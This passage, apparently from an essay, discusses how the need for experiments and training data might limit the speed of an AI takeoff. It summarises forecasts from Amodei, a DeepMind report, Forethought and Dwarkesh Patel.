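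Of these studies, only the Battleship one reports how close its questions came to a theoretical maximum. Without that comparison, a system that beats other methods by a factor of three may be far from the best possible or very close to it.

### Experiments in the debate about AI takeoff

Once AI systems can do AI research, they might improve themselves and then transform other sciences very quickly, a process often called *takeoff*. Its speed would depend partly on how many experiments the systems had to wait for.

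Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers have to repeat some experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn things they could not have deduced. He still expects a large gain because much of the progress in biology comes from a few new measurement tools, and researchers can develop many of these in parallel. The theoretical bounds also show that some problems need many rounds of experiments and that better instruments can reduce the number of experiments needed. But no theorem gives the number of rounds needed to cure cancer, so the 5 to 10 years are an estimate.

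*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point about AI research itself. Even digital researchers who think at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish. The report also cites a theorem that AIXI, an ideal agent that adds planning to Solomonoff induction, earns the highest possible expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. But AIXI is impossible to compute, and the theorem does not give the number of experiments any particular science needs. Genewein and colleagues expect more capable systems to need fewer experiments because they would have better hypotheses, but treat the size of the remaining delay as an open question.

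For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI progress would be if 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues and thought 30 times as fast. This would mean 900 times as much thinking, but the computing power available for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. The respondents expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, with experiments as the main bottleneck. Their estimates of the gain from better experimental design ranged from 10–15% to a factor of two to five.

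One of the five argued that noise in the results limits how much skill at choosing experiments can help. This agrees with the limit set by channel capacity. The numbers are guesses from a small group that Forethought found through its own contacts.

Other arguments are about the data needed to train AI systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from the same data, but a standard formula for how performance depends on size and data implies that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. The formula is an empirical fit to one kind of model, so it is not a lower bound for all learning methods, and people learn from far less.

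Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects AI researchers to find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. The author would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a rapid, software-driven takeoff. This too is an estimate, and it mostly concerns skills that people already have. Recordings of people at work would not contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

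According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, both sides mostly agree that experiments done in sequence would still cause delays after such a takeoff. Its example is an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Amodei suggests shortening the wait by finding reliable signs of ageing that researchers can measure early. They could then test new medicines much faster, but they would still have to check at some point that these signs predict how long people live.
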